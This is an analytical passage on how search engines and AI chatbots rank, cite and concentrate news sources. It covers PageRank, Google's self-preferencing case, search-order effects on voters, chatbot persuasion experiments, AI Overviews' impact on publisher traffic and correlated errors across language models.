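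Suppose the web consists of three pages about the chemical leak. The newspaper's investigation links to the state agency's test results and to the statement by the plant's owner. The owner's statement links to the agency, and the agency links to the newspaper. The first term of the formula is then 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.05, and the scores have to satisfy three equations:

PR(agency) = 0.05 + 0.85 × [PR(newspaper) ÷ 2 + PR(owner)]

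PR(newspaper) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(agency)

PR(owner) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(newspaper) ÷ 2

The solution is 0.397 for the agency, 0.388 for the newspaper and 0.215 for the owner. The newspaper and the owner each have one incoming link, but the newspaper scores higher because it gets all of the agency's vote, while the owner gets half of the newspaper's. The calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone tested the water properly.

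It is also easy to cheat. If the owner sets up ten dummy pages that link only to its statement, the statement's score rises from 55% to 79% of the newspaper's. Website owners did this on a large scale, and people began buying and selling links. In 2011 David Segal reported in *The New York Times* that the department store chain J.C. Penney had been coming top for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" with the help of thousands of paid links on unrelated sites. Google then manually lowered the chain's rankings. Such penalties also led to complaints, including the Search King lawsuit.

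Google also employs thousands of contractors, called quality raters, to score search results according to long written guidelines, which it has published in full since 2015. Raters look into who is behind a page and what others say about them, and assess the page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. The standards are highest for pages that could affect someone's health, money or safety. Engineers use the scores to decide whether a proposed version of the algorithm gives better results than the current one. The scores don't change the rankings of the pages being rated. For Panda, a 2011 update aimed at low-quality sites, engineers asked testers questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card, then looked for measurable features that separated the trusted sites from the others.

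Marketers can read the guidelines too, and the outward signs of expertise are easy to fake. In 2023 the news site Futurism found product reviews on the *Sports Illustrated* website credited to invented people with computer-generated portraits. Some site owners also complained of bias. Joseph Mercola, who runs an alternative-health site, said in 2019 that a Google update had wiped out nearly all its search traffic, and he blamed the raters' guidelines. Google would presumably say the guidelines were working as intended. Whether the result was bias or good judgement depends on whether the guidelines are right about medicine, and a site's owner has no way to argue that with the raters.

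A third approach scored sites by the accuracy of what they state. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google used software to extract 2.8 billion facts from the web, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "nationality" and a country. Their method estimates which facts are true partly from how many sites state them, scores each site by how many of its facts seem true, and then revises its estimates of the facts by giving the better sites more weight. It repeats these steps until the scores settle, and is designed to separate a site's mistakes from those of the extraction software. The accuracy scores were almost unrelated to the sites' popularity, as measured by PageRank. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

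Google never announced that it had put the method into its search engine. Dong and colleagues recognised that a site could game the method by adding many trivial, undisputed facts. When the press reported the idea, Anthony Watts, whose website disputes mainstream climate science, objected that nobody can argue with a machine. People who don't sympathise with Watts could still share this worry. If a hundred sites repeat the agency's figure for the river and the newspaper correctly reports a different one, the method would at first count the newspaper as wrong.

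### How Google favoured its own shopping service

Brin and Page warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". The best-documented case against Google concerns a related conflict of interest, between its search engine and its comparison shopping service, which listed prices from many shops. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over its treatment of such services. Google's service, first called Froogle, had done badly, and Google wrote in a 2006 internal document that it "simply doesn't work".

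According to the Commission, from 2008 Google placed its own comparison service at or near the top of its results, in a box with pictures. It also applied algorithms, including Panda, that pushed rival services down, and exempted its own service from them. The highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page of results. The Commission found that traffic to Google's service rose 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany over the period of the abuse, while traffic to some rivals suddenly fell by 85% in Britain and 92% in Germany. It also cited evidence that moving the same page from first to third place cuts its clicks by about half.

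Google argued that the boxes improved its results and that shoppers had moved to Amazon and other marketplaces. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024, 16 years after the conduct began. The case shows that a company that ranks sites can demote a whole class of competitors for years through rules that look like quality control. To prove this, the Commission needed Google's internal documents and 5.2 terabytes of search results, which supports Bracha's point that a demoted site can seldom discover this for itself. The offence was that a dominant company had treated its own service and its rivals' differently, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google's results were worse for users. The ruling also doesn't concern news.

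Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI tools retrieve more pages from Google-owned sites than ordinary search does, but this is much weaker evidence of self-preference. They compared the retrieved sources and couldn't see whether Google had applied different rules to its own pages. Google-owned videos might simply suit some questions.

### Search order and voting preferences

People mostly click on search results near the top. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, the first result got 32.5% of them, the second got 17.6%, and everything beyond the first page got 8.5%. The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson cited these figures in *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), which tested whether the order of results can also change people's votes. Epstein reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), written testimony to the US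 Senate.

The first three of their five experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, which gave everyone the same 30 real search results, and answered again. One group saw the results most favourable to Gillard first, another saw those most favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw them in an order that favoured neither. In the second and third experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one result that favoured the other candidate into fourth or third place.

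Epstein and Robertson measured the effect by what they call vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase after the search in the number of people in the two biased groups who backed the candidate favoured by their group's results. In the first experiment, that number rose from 31 (8 in the Gillard group and 23 in the Abbott group) to 46 (22 and 24), an increase of 48.4%. The second and third experiments gave 63.3% and 36.7%, and in the third no participant showed any awareness of the bias.

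Almost all of the first result came from the Gillard group, which by chance began with only 8 Gillard voters out of 34, compared with 17 in the control group. The group might have moved partway back towards an even split whatever order of results it saw. The fourth experiment is more convincing, because it had 2,100 participants from all 50 US states and the groups began almost level. After the search, 70% of people in the group whose results favoured Gillard chose Gillard, compared with 54% in the control group and 33% in the group whose results favoured Abbott. The VMP was 37.1%. That is a large effect for a change in order alone, but the participants were choosing between two foreign politicians they knew almost nothing about.

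The fifth experiment was more realistic. Its participants were 2,150 undecided voters across India during the 2014 general election, who already knew the three main candidates well. The VMP fell to 10.6%. Familiarity with the candidates also mattered in the American sample, where the VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about them and 19.3% among those who said they knew more.

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues that even 10.6% gives the wrong impression, because the measure adds together the shifts towards rival candidates, although anyone manipulating a real election would favour only one. In India, each candidate gained between 2% and 4% of the voters in the group whose results favoured them. People often quote two larger figures, which have further problems. To reach about 20% in India, Epstein and Robertson left out 56 people who had moved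 away from the favoured candidate, reasoning that a search company could avoid showing biased results to such people. The 80% figure comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American sample. Zweig compares searching through many subgroups for a high number to throwing dice until a run of sixes turns up.

Zweig also rejects the formula that Epstein and Robertson use to estimate the largest winning margin a search engine could overturn:

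W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. If 80% are online, 10% of them are undecided and the VMP is 25%, then W is 2% of the vote. This objection seems too strong. If undecided voters start out evenly split, each person who switches moves a vote from one side to the other, so the margin changes by twice the share of people who switch. The VMP roughly measures that change. The assumption that the effect is the same for every undecided voter is weaker. In a commentary on the study, Brookings notes that many voters don't use search engines to learn about candidates.

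The basic effect has held up in later experiments, though Epstein has been involved in most of them. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2018), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0%. A warning that the results were biased reduced it to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found shifts in opinion on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality among people without strong views on them. Epstein and Robertson had admitted in 2015 that the effect might fade within hours, but argued that repeated exposure would probably strengthen it. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, from Epstein's institute, offers some support: vote manipulation power grew from 14.3% after one biased search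 to 22.6% after three. That experiment had about 200 participants and didn't test what people believed weeks later.

Other research suggests that the order of results matters mainly because it affects what people read. In the behavioural test in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), a biased order predicted opinion changes only when participants clicked through to the articles. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) tracked people's actual browsing and found that a news result's position helped predict whether they chose it, while familiarity with the outlet did not. A high ranking can therefore bring a little-known outlet readers it wouldn't otherwise have had.

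The laboratory work shows that search companies could influence voters through rankings, but it doesn't show that they have swung elections. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) reviews audits of real search engines and reports that they found little evidence of the biased rankings Epstein and Robertson feared. Even when people on the left and right typed different queries, Google tended to show them much the same mainstream results. The audits suggest that companies haven't made much use of their power to influence voters, at least in ways outsiders can see.

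### Covert and open persuasion by chatbots

A biased chatbot answer might be more persuasive than a biased list of links, because it gives readers what the chatbot took from the sources without their having to click anything. In the closest of Epstein's experiments to this, reported in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, participants saw a biased answer box above search results or heard a single biased answer from a simulated voice assistant. These answers could also shift preferences. But the experiments had the same weakness as the earlier work, because participants gave their opinions immediately after a short session designed around one topic.

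Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed people for much longer. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

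The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because in ordinary life people don't have to listen to a chatbot's arguments. That is a good reason to doubt that a company could turn the public against a policy by slanting background remarks, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of choosing sources. The experiment varied the chatbot's arguments, not its sources, and covered only one policy, on which participants had already given a view. Someone who asks whether the tap water is safe has raised the subject, wants an answer and may have no opinion yet. The Australian and Indian results suggest that such people are easier to sway than voters who know the candidates.

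Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of Google's AI Overviews took a stance on sensitive questions, including political ones, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. These experiments did not test how much an overview's stance moves people, or whether changing its sources would change the effect. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) report that references significantly increase people's trust in AI search results. Very few readers open the references, so a respected agency's name may lend credibility to an answer that the agency wouldn't endorse.

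### What AI answers do to publishers' traffic

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to search pages without an AI Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and wording of the query and for individual habits. However, Google chooses when to show an overview, and it may do so more often for questions that can be answered in a sentence or two.

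Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to remove the overviews for a randomly chosen group while others saw Google as usual. The experiment ran for two weeks in early 2026 with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, according to the trade site PPC Land. When an overview appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8%, and searches without a click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements didn't change. The drop in unpaid clicks came from searches where the overview was at the top of the page.

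Agarwal and Sen found no sign that the remaining clicks were of higher quality, as Google has claimed they are. Visitors in both groups stayed about as long and left immediately about as often. People who saw overviews also didn't rate their searches as better or the information as easier to find. In a separate experiment, which the search marketer Lazuk (2026) describes in *Examining New Research*, Stephanie Wang and colleagues also found that AI in search led to fewer referrals and no better experience.

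The 39.8% applies only to searches that produce an overview, so the total loss depends on how common overviews are. They appeared for about 18% of searches in the March 2025 browsing data, and for 51.5% of the representative queries that Grossman and colleagues ran that December. On the crude assumption that all searches would otherwise produce equal numbers of clicks, publishers would lose about 7% of their clicks from Google at the first rate and 20% at the second. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in languages where Google hadn't yet introduced overviews, and estimated that overviews cut traffic to the English ones by about 15%, which is within that range.

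Publishers' own figures are often more dramatic. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the British competition regulator that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. That figure is a worst case, and DMG Media was asking the regulator for help. Industry estimates also tend to combine the effects of different causes. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to another public website, and notes that search traffic to *Business Insider* fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google didn't launch AI Overviews in the United States until May 2024, so they can't explain all of that decline.

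These studies measure the effect of an AI answer appearing, not the effect of it citing one publisher instead of another. Citations inside overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data, so a typical publisher seems to lose much more from the existence of the overview than it could gain by being cited in it. That gives Google more power over publishers through the layout of the page, which it alone decides, than through the choice of sources. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes an exception, a site that opted out of the features and estimated that they had been sending it 21% of its clicks. Clicks on the site's ordinary listings may have risen afterwards, which would make the net loss smaller.

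Evidence of this kind has legal consequences. In September 2025 the US judge Amit Mehta declined to give publishers a way to keep their material out of Google's AI products, noting that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the experiment by Agarwal and Sen now supplies the missing evidence, too late for that case, though regulators in Europe, Britain, Brazil and India can still use it. Radsch directs a centre that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, but the experiment is better evidence about clicks than anything Mehta had.

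The editorial view assumes that a publisher unhappy with one ranker can turn to another. ChatGPT is the obvious alternative to Google, since OpenAI said in November 2026 that its search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, but it sends publishers few readers. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a recorded link from it, compared with 9.6% for Google. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many people use ChatGPT to write or calculate and don't need a source, but publishers get few visitors from it either way.

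ChatGPT sends visitors disproportionately to reference works, academic sites and software tools, and less to sites that depend on advertising, as many newspapers do. It may also reduce the traffic that publishers get from elsewhere. Shi and colleagues found that after households started using ChatGPT, their use of Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, then fell by about 39% of its earlier average within 20 to 30 weeks. Because people who take up ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, the researchers also studied what happened after OpenAI opened its search feature to people without accounts on 5 February 2025. They found no detectable change in conventional searches overall, but a drop of 35.8% among households that had previously searched relatively little. When a reader moves from Google to ChatGPT, the local newspaper in the river town is therefore more likely to lose that visitor than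 to receive them by another route.

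## How concentrated the cited sources are, and how independent the models are

AI answers send publishers fewer readers than ordinary search does, and they divide the remaining attention unequally. How much of it a small outlet can expect depends on how widely the systems spread their citations. Asking a second chatbot helps a reader less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

### Measuring concentration

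Competition regulators often measure concentration by the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it for citations, take each outlet's percentage share, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 10,000 if one outlet gets every citation and close to 0 if thousands of outlets get a few each. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the large ones. An outlet with 34% of citations adds 1,156 to the index, while 34 outlets with 1% each add only 34 together. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of outlets, the number of equally cited outlets that would produce the same score. For an index of 2,000, that number is five.

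Some studies use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every cited outlet gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when one outlet gets nearly all of them. It can mislead because it usually covers only the outlets that a system cited at least once. Suppose a chatbot cites ten outlets 100 times each. The Gini coefficient is 0 and the HHI is 1,000. If the chatbot then also cites 90 small outlets once each, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.82, as if small outlets had become much worse off, while the HHI falls to 842.

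### A few outlets get much of the news

Roa Powell and Carsten Jung put 100 questions about British news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in October and November 2025 for *AI's got news for you*, a report from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. Another chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the questions, which ranged from politics to sport. Google produced an overview for 61 of them. Powell and Jung analysed more than 2,500 links, counting only citations within the text of an answer and counting a repeated link once.

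For this test, IPPR's press release *Revealed* (2026) reports the share of answers that cite each outlet, while *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports each outlet's share of all citations to news outlets. Only the shares of citations can be used to calculate the HHI, because one answer can cite several outlets, so the shares of answers can add up to more than 100%.

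| Tool | Leading news outlet | Share of answers citing it | Share of news citations | Contribution to HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | *Guardian* | 58% | 27% | 729 |
| Gemini | *Guardian* | 53% | 37% | 1,369 |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% | 1,681 |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% | 961 |

The *Guardian* appeared in more of ChatGPT's answers than Gemini's but had a smaller share of ChatGPT's citations, presumably because ChatGPT cited more of the paper's competitors alongside it. ChatGPT cited the *Telegraph* in 4% of its answers, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. The BBC led on two tools and did not appear in the other two, partly because it blocks some AI companies' crawlers. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Perplexity would therefore see a different leading outlet, though each tool relies heavily on one outlet.

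On average, the leading outlet received 34% of a tool's news citations, about four times as many as the next one. A tool that matched both averages would give its second outlet 8.5%. Its HHI would be about 1,230 to 1,700, depending on how it divided the rest, which is the same concentration as six to eight equally cited outlets.

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen calculated the index from IPPR's figures for each AI tool's ten leading brands. Nielsen compared the results with 2017 British data on television viewing, print circulation and the different ways people reached news online, and concluded that attention was far more concentrated in the AI tools than in any other form of access. In 2017, attention was much more concentrated when people went directly to news sites than when they arrived through search, social media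 or news aggregators. Nielsen also cites a French study by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch, which used a somewhat different method and got results of around 2,000, the level Nielsen treats as the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Nielsen warns that the two sets of British figures are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what people read, whereas the AI figures come from questions that researchers chose, each of which counts equally however many people would ask it. Today's British news traffic may also be more concentrated than the 2017 comparison suggests. Carragher (2026) estimates in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* that the BBC alone gets 40% of visits to British news sites whose owners are known, and puts the HHI for those owners at 1,877. Grouping sites by owner and leaving out those with unknown owners both tend to raise the index.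 Even so, it isn't clear that AI tools concentrate attention more than British readers' own choices do.

Across many countries, though, AI citations do seem to be more concentrated than news traffic. Carragher compared citations by five AI systems with traffic to the same news sites in up to 76 countries. In the median country, the concentration of citations, measured by HHI, was 1.23 times that of traffic for Grok, 1.35 times for ChatGPT, 1.57 times for AI Overviews and 2.08 times for Gemini. The increase tended to be larger where ownership was initially less concentrated, so countries with the most varied news could lose the most variety.

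In a hypothetical scenario from Carragher, all American search traffic goes through AI Overviews and readers visit news sites in proportion to the citations. The concentration of US news traffic would then rise by 33.3%, compared with an estimated 9.9% from Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. However, readers seldom follow citations, and nobody has shown that traffic will come to match them. Carragher acknowledges that some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable, since an AI answer has room for few sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports an average of 3.4 different sites per response for AI search engines and 7.3 for traditional ones. A system that keeps only the first few sources for each question will usually drop the smaller outlets.

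### How much the company and the question matter

IPPR asked only about news in one country, which makes high concentration more likely. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The citations date from March to May 2025 and came from AI Search Arena, a website where people asked whatever they liked and compared two models' answers. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press received 12.2%.

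Adding the squares of the shares that Yang lists gives an HHI of about 800 for OpenAI, the same as if 12 or 13 outlets had equal shares, and less than 130 each for Google and Perplexity. These figures are well below those for British news, as one would expect when users in many countries ask about everything from film to software. But OpenAI's models were still about six times as concentrated as Google's or Perplexity's on the same website, so the kind of question can't be the whole explanation. Yang's Gini coefficients also illustrate the problem with that measure. Perplexity's is higher than Google's (0.77 against 0.69), even though its top 20 outlets received a smaller share, because it cited 1,430 news outlets to Google's 881, many of them only once or twice.

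A comparison of Google with the Chinese search engine Baidu also suggests that how a company designs its AI search affects how concentrated the sources are. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that one site supplied 27.1% of the sources in Baidu's AI answers to Chinese-language queries. The leading site in Google's Chinese-language answers supplied 6.6%, and in its English ones 5.5%, so language alone can't explain the difference.

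*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) measures the concentration of visits rather than citations, using estimates of the traffic that 8,082 news and media sites received in 2025. The HHI for visits from ordinary search was 57, the same as if about 175 sites had received equal shares. For the five AI platforms, it ranged from 166 for Grok (about 60 equal sites) to 475 for Perplexity (about 21). Newspapers received 23.6% of the visits from ordinary search but only 6% to 13% of those from AI platforms, which sent a larger share to academic journals, foundations and other organisations. Perplexity's visits were the most concentrated, although its citations were widely spread in Yang's data. The two studies covered different users and periods, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a platform by its citations alone.

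Models also favour some outlets when they aren't searching the web. In *AI News Audit*, a McGill University study, Bridgman and Owen (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI short descriptions of 2,267 Canadian news stories, with web search switched off. When a model showed some knowledge of a story from before its training ended, it gave no source 92% of the time. Across all the answers, the models named an outlet as their source 761 times. They named the public broadcaster CBC News 238 times and the *Globe and Mail* 93 times, compared with 10 times for the *Toronto Star* and once for the *Montreal Gazette*. Regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver hardly appeared.

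Grok produced 95% of those totals, so they mostly reflect one model's habits. The models also recommended an outlet 6,845 times, usually when they didn't know about the story, and Claude made 71% of these recommendations. CBC News led that list too, which makes its lead more convincing. But Bridgman and Owen took all their stories from national outlets, so regional papers were less likely to appear than in a test that included local news. In a separate test of 140 articles with search switched on, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. So the systems can use a newspaper's work, and even link to it, without readers learning which newspaper it was.

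### Obscure sites get citations too

Some studies seem to contradict these findings, because they show that AI search uses less popular sites than ordinary search does. In Grossman and colleagues' comparison of Google's products, Gemini retrieved the largest number of distinct sites from outside the 10,000 most popular. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the median popularity rank of cited sites, where 1 is the most popular, was 2,352 for ordinary search and 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar model. More than 40% of the links in AI Overviews weren't among the first 100 ordinary results for the same query.

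One OpenAI search tool in the same study was an exception. The sites it cited had a median rank of 1,124, so they tended to be more popular than those in ordinary search. According to Zhou and colleagues, *The Rise of AI Search* also shows that AI Overviews include fewer little-visited sites. But most of the findings on both sides can be true together, because popularity and concentration are different. If a chatbot cited the same obscure chemistry journal in every answer, its citations would be highly concentrated on a site that almost nobody visits.

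A system can also rely heavily on a few sites while citing thousands of others occasionally. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gives figures for ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. The 25 most-cited sites received between 16% and 32% of each system's citations, but between 72% and 88% of the sites had no more than two citations each. Someone who counted only the sites would conclude that AI search was opening up the web, and would miss how many of the citations went to the top 25. The river town's newspaper could easily be one of the thousands with a citation or two, which would help a resident who asked about the leak but wouldn't add much to the newspaper's income.

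Results also depend on whether researchers pool everybody's activity. Shi and colleagues found that visits from ChatGPT to websites of all kinds were less concentrated than visits from Google, with an HHI of about 55 compared with 191. A few sites, such as Reddit, Amazon and TikTok, receive a large share of the visits from Google. But the difference disappeared when they compared the two services within the same household and week. Among households that followed at least ten links from each service in a week, visits from ChatGPT were more concentrated. This is probably because different households use ChatGPT to reach different specialist sites. If a nurse keeps returning to a medical journal and a programmer to a software manual, their combined visits look varied even though each person keeps visiting the same site.

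A chatbot that cites five outlets in each answer may be citing the same five every time, which a single answer can't show. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) accounts for this by choosing two answers at random, then one outlet at random from each, and measuring how often the two outlets match. If they match 5% of the time, the effective number of outlets is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. The study concludes that language models use less diverse and less local news than search engines do.

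### How many judges five chatbots amount to

Even if every chatbot relied on a few outlets, readers might protect themselves by asking several chatbots. By Alvin Goldman's reasoning about second opinions, this doesn't help if the chatbots always err together. It helps a good deal if their errors are independent. For example, if five chatbots are each independently wrong about the town's water 20% of the time, a resident who goes with the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time.

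Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes, and a short derivation shows how much several judges are then worth. Suppose that n chatbots each estimate the amount of a chemical in the water. Their errors average out at zero in the long run, each has variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If the resident takes the average of the estimates, the variance of its error is:

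(1 ÷ n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The first term in the square brackets comes from the n separate errors, and the second from the tendency of each to move with the other n − 1. For m independent judges, the variance would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With five models and an error correlation (ρ) of 0.7, m is 5 ÷ 3.8, or about 1.3. Adding more models hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 1.4. If the correlation were 0.2, five models would count as about 2.8 independent ones.

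The formula assumes all the models are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also leaves out any bias they share. If every chatbot relies on an agency figure that is too low, averaging their answers won't correct it, however independent their other errors are.

The wider worry about shared errors is called algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised it in 2021. They showed that a common scoring method can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgments would. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe the problem as the tendency of models with shared components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs.

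Their analysis of simple yes-or-no classifiers suggests that rare groups are most at risk. If the training data contain no examples of a group, every model that learns from them may misjudge that group. Repeating the training with different random settings won't help, because the examples are still missing. Suppose the group makes up one in a thousand cases. A random sample of 1,000 cases will miss it completely about 37% of the time, a sample of 2,000 about 14%, and a sample of 3,000 about 5%. Chatbots are far more complicated, but a small newspaper with few pages in the training data is in a similar position, and competing companies might all overlook it for the same reason.

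### Shared mistakes on exams and forecasts

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses existing results from multiple-choice exams to measure how often models make the same mistakes. One set contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

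Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, readers may therefore see fewer mistakes but have less chance of catching the remaining ones by asking another chatbot.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But the simulation shows that having many decision-makers can do little to help someone they all judge in much the same way. Having several AI companies would likewise do little to help a newspaper that they all ranked low.

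The correlations in forecasting look higher still. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent judges. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", a shared bias that averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove.

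Spiro calls the models a single oracle with noise and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Part of the models' correlation also comes from the way Spiro measures error. Suppose two people each toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 30% and 70% for events that happen half the time. Both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.86 even though the two people chose independently. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't prove that the models reason alike, though it does mean that averaging their forecasts would remove little of the error.

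These models are also well behind current ones. Spiro found no clear sign that people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus users' forecasts moved towards the models' later predictions, but the general movement towards the right answer could explain this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models', so they had little reason to defer to a chatbot.

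### How much agreement to expect

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the choice of baseline can largely determine the result. They are partly criticising their own earlier work, since Garg also co-wrote the study of exam errors and Raghavan helped to formalise the idea of monoculture.

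Their main example is the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two students sit an exam separately, and each has a 90% chance of getting each question right in the easy half and a 30% chance in the hard half. Each will get about 60% of the questions right. A baseline that uses only this overall accuracy predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 52% of the questions (0.6² + 0.4²). They will actually match on about 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. The extra 18 percentage points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions, though they could be mistaken for evidence of copying.

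Jo and colleagues re-analysed the exam data with a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct response depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the model could also account for wrong options that almost every test-taker tends to choose. Most of the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

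That doesn't prove that the models are independent. The analysis has to estimate how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong, so if all of them share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably have a good deal in common, the measured correlation almost vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming more dependence between the models than the baseline already includes. They conclude that researchers have to justify their baseline and their choice of models, because they can't settle either from the data alone.

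The right baseline depends on the question being asked. For a developer or regulator trying to make models more independent, it matters a great deal whether the models make the same mistakes because they share training data or because the questions are hard for everyone. The reason matters much less to the resident asking about tap water. If five chatbots are all likely to give the same wrong answer, their agreement is weak evidence whatever the cause, and adjusting for question difficulty in a statistical model doesn't make the fifth answer more useful.

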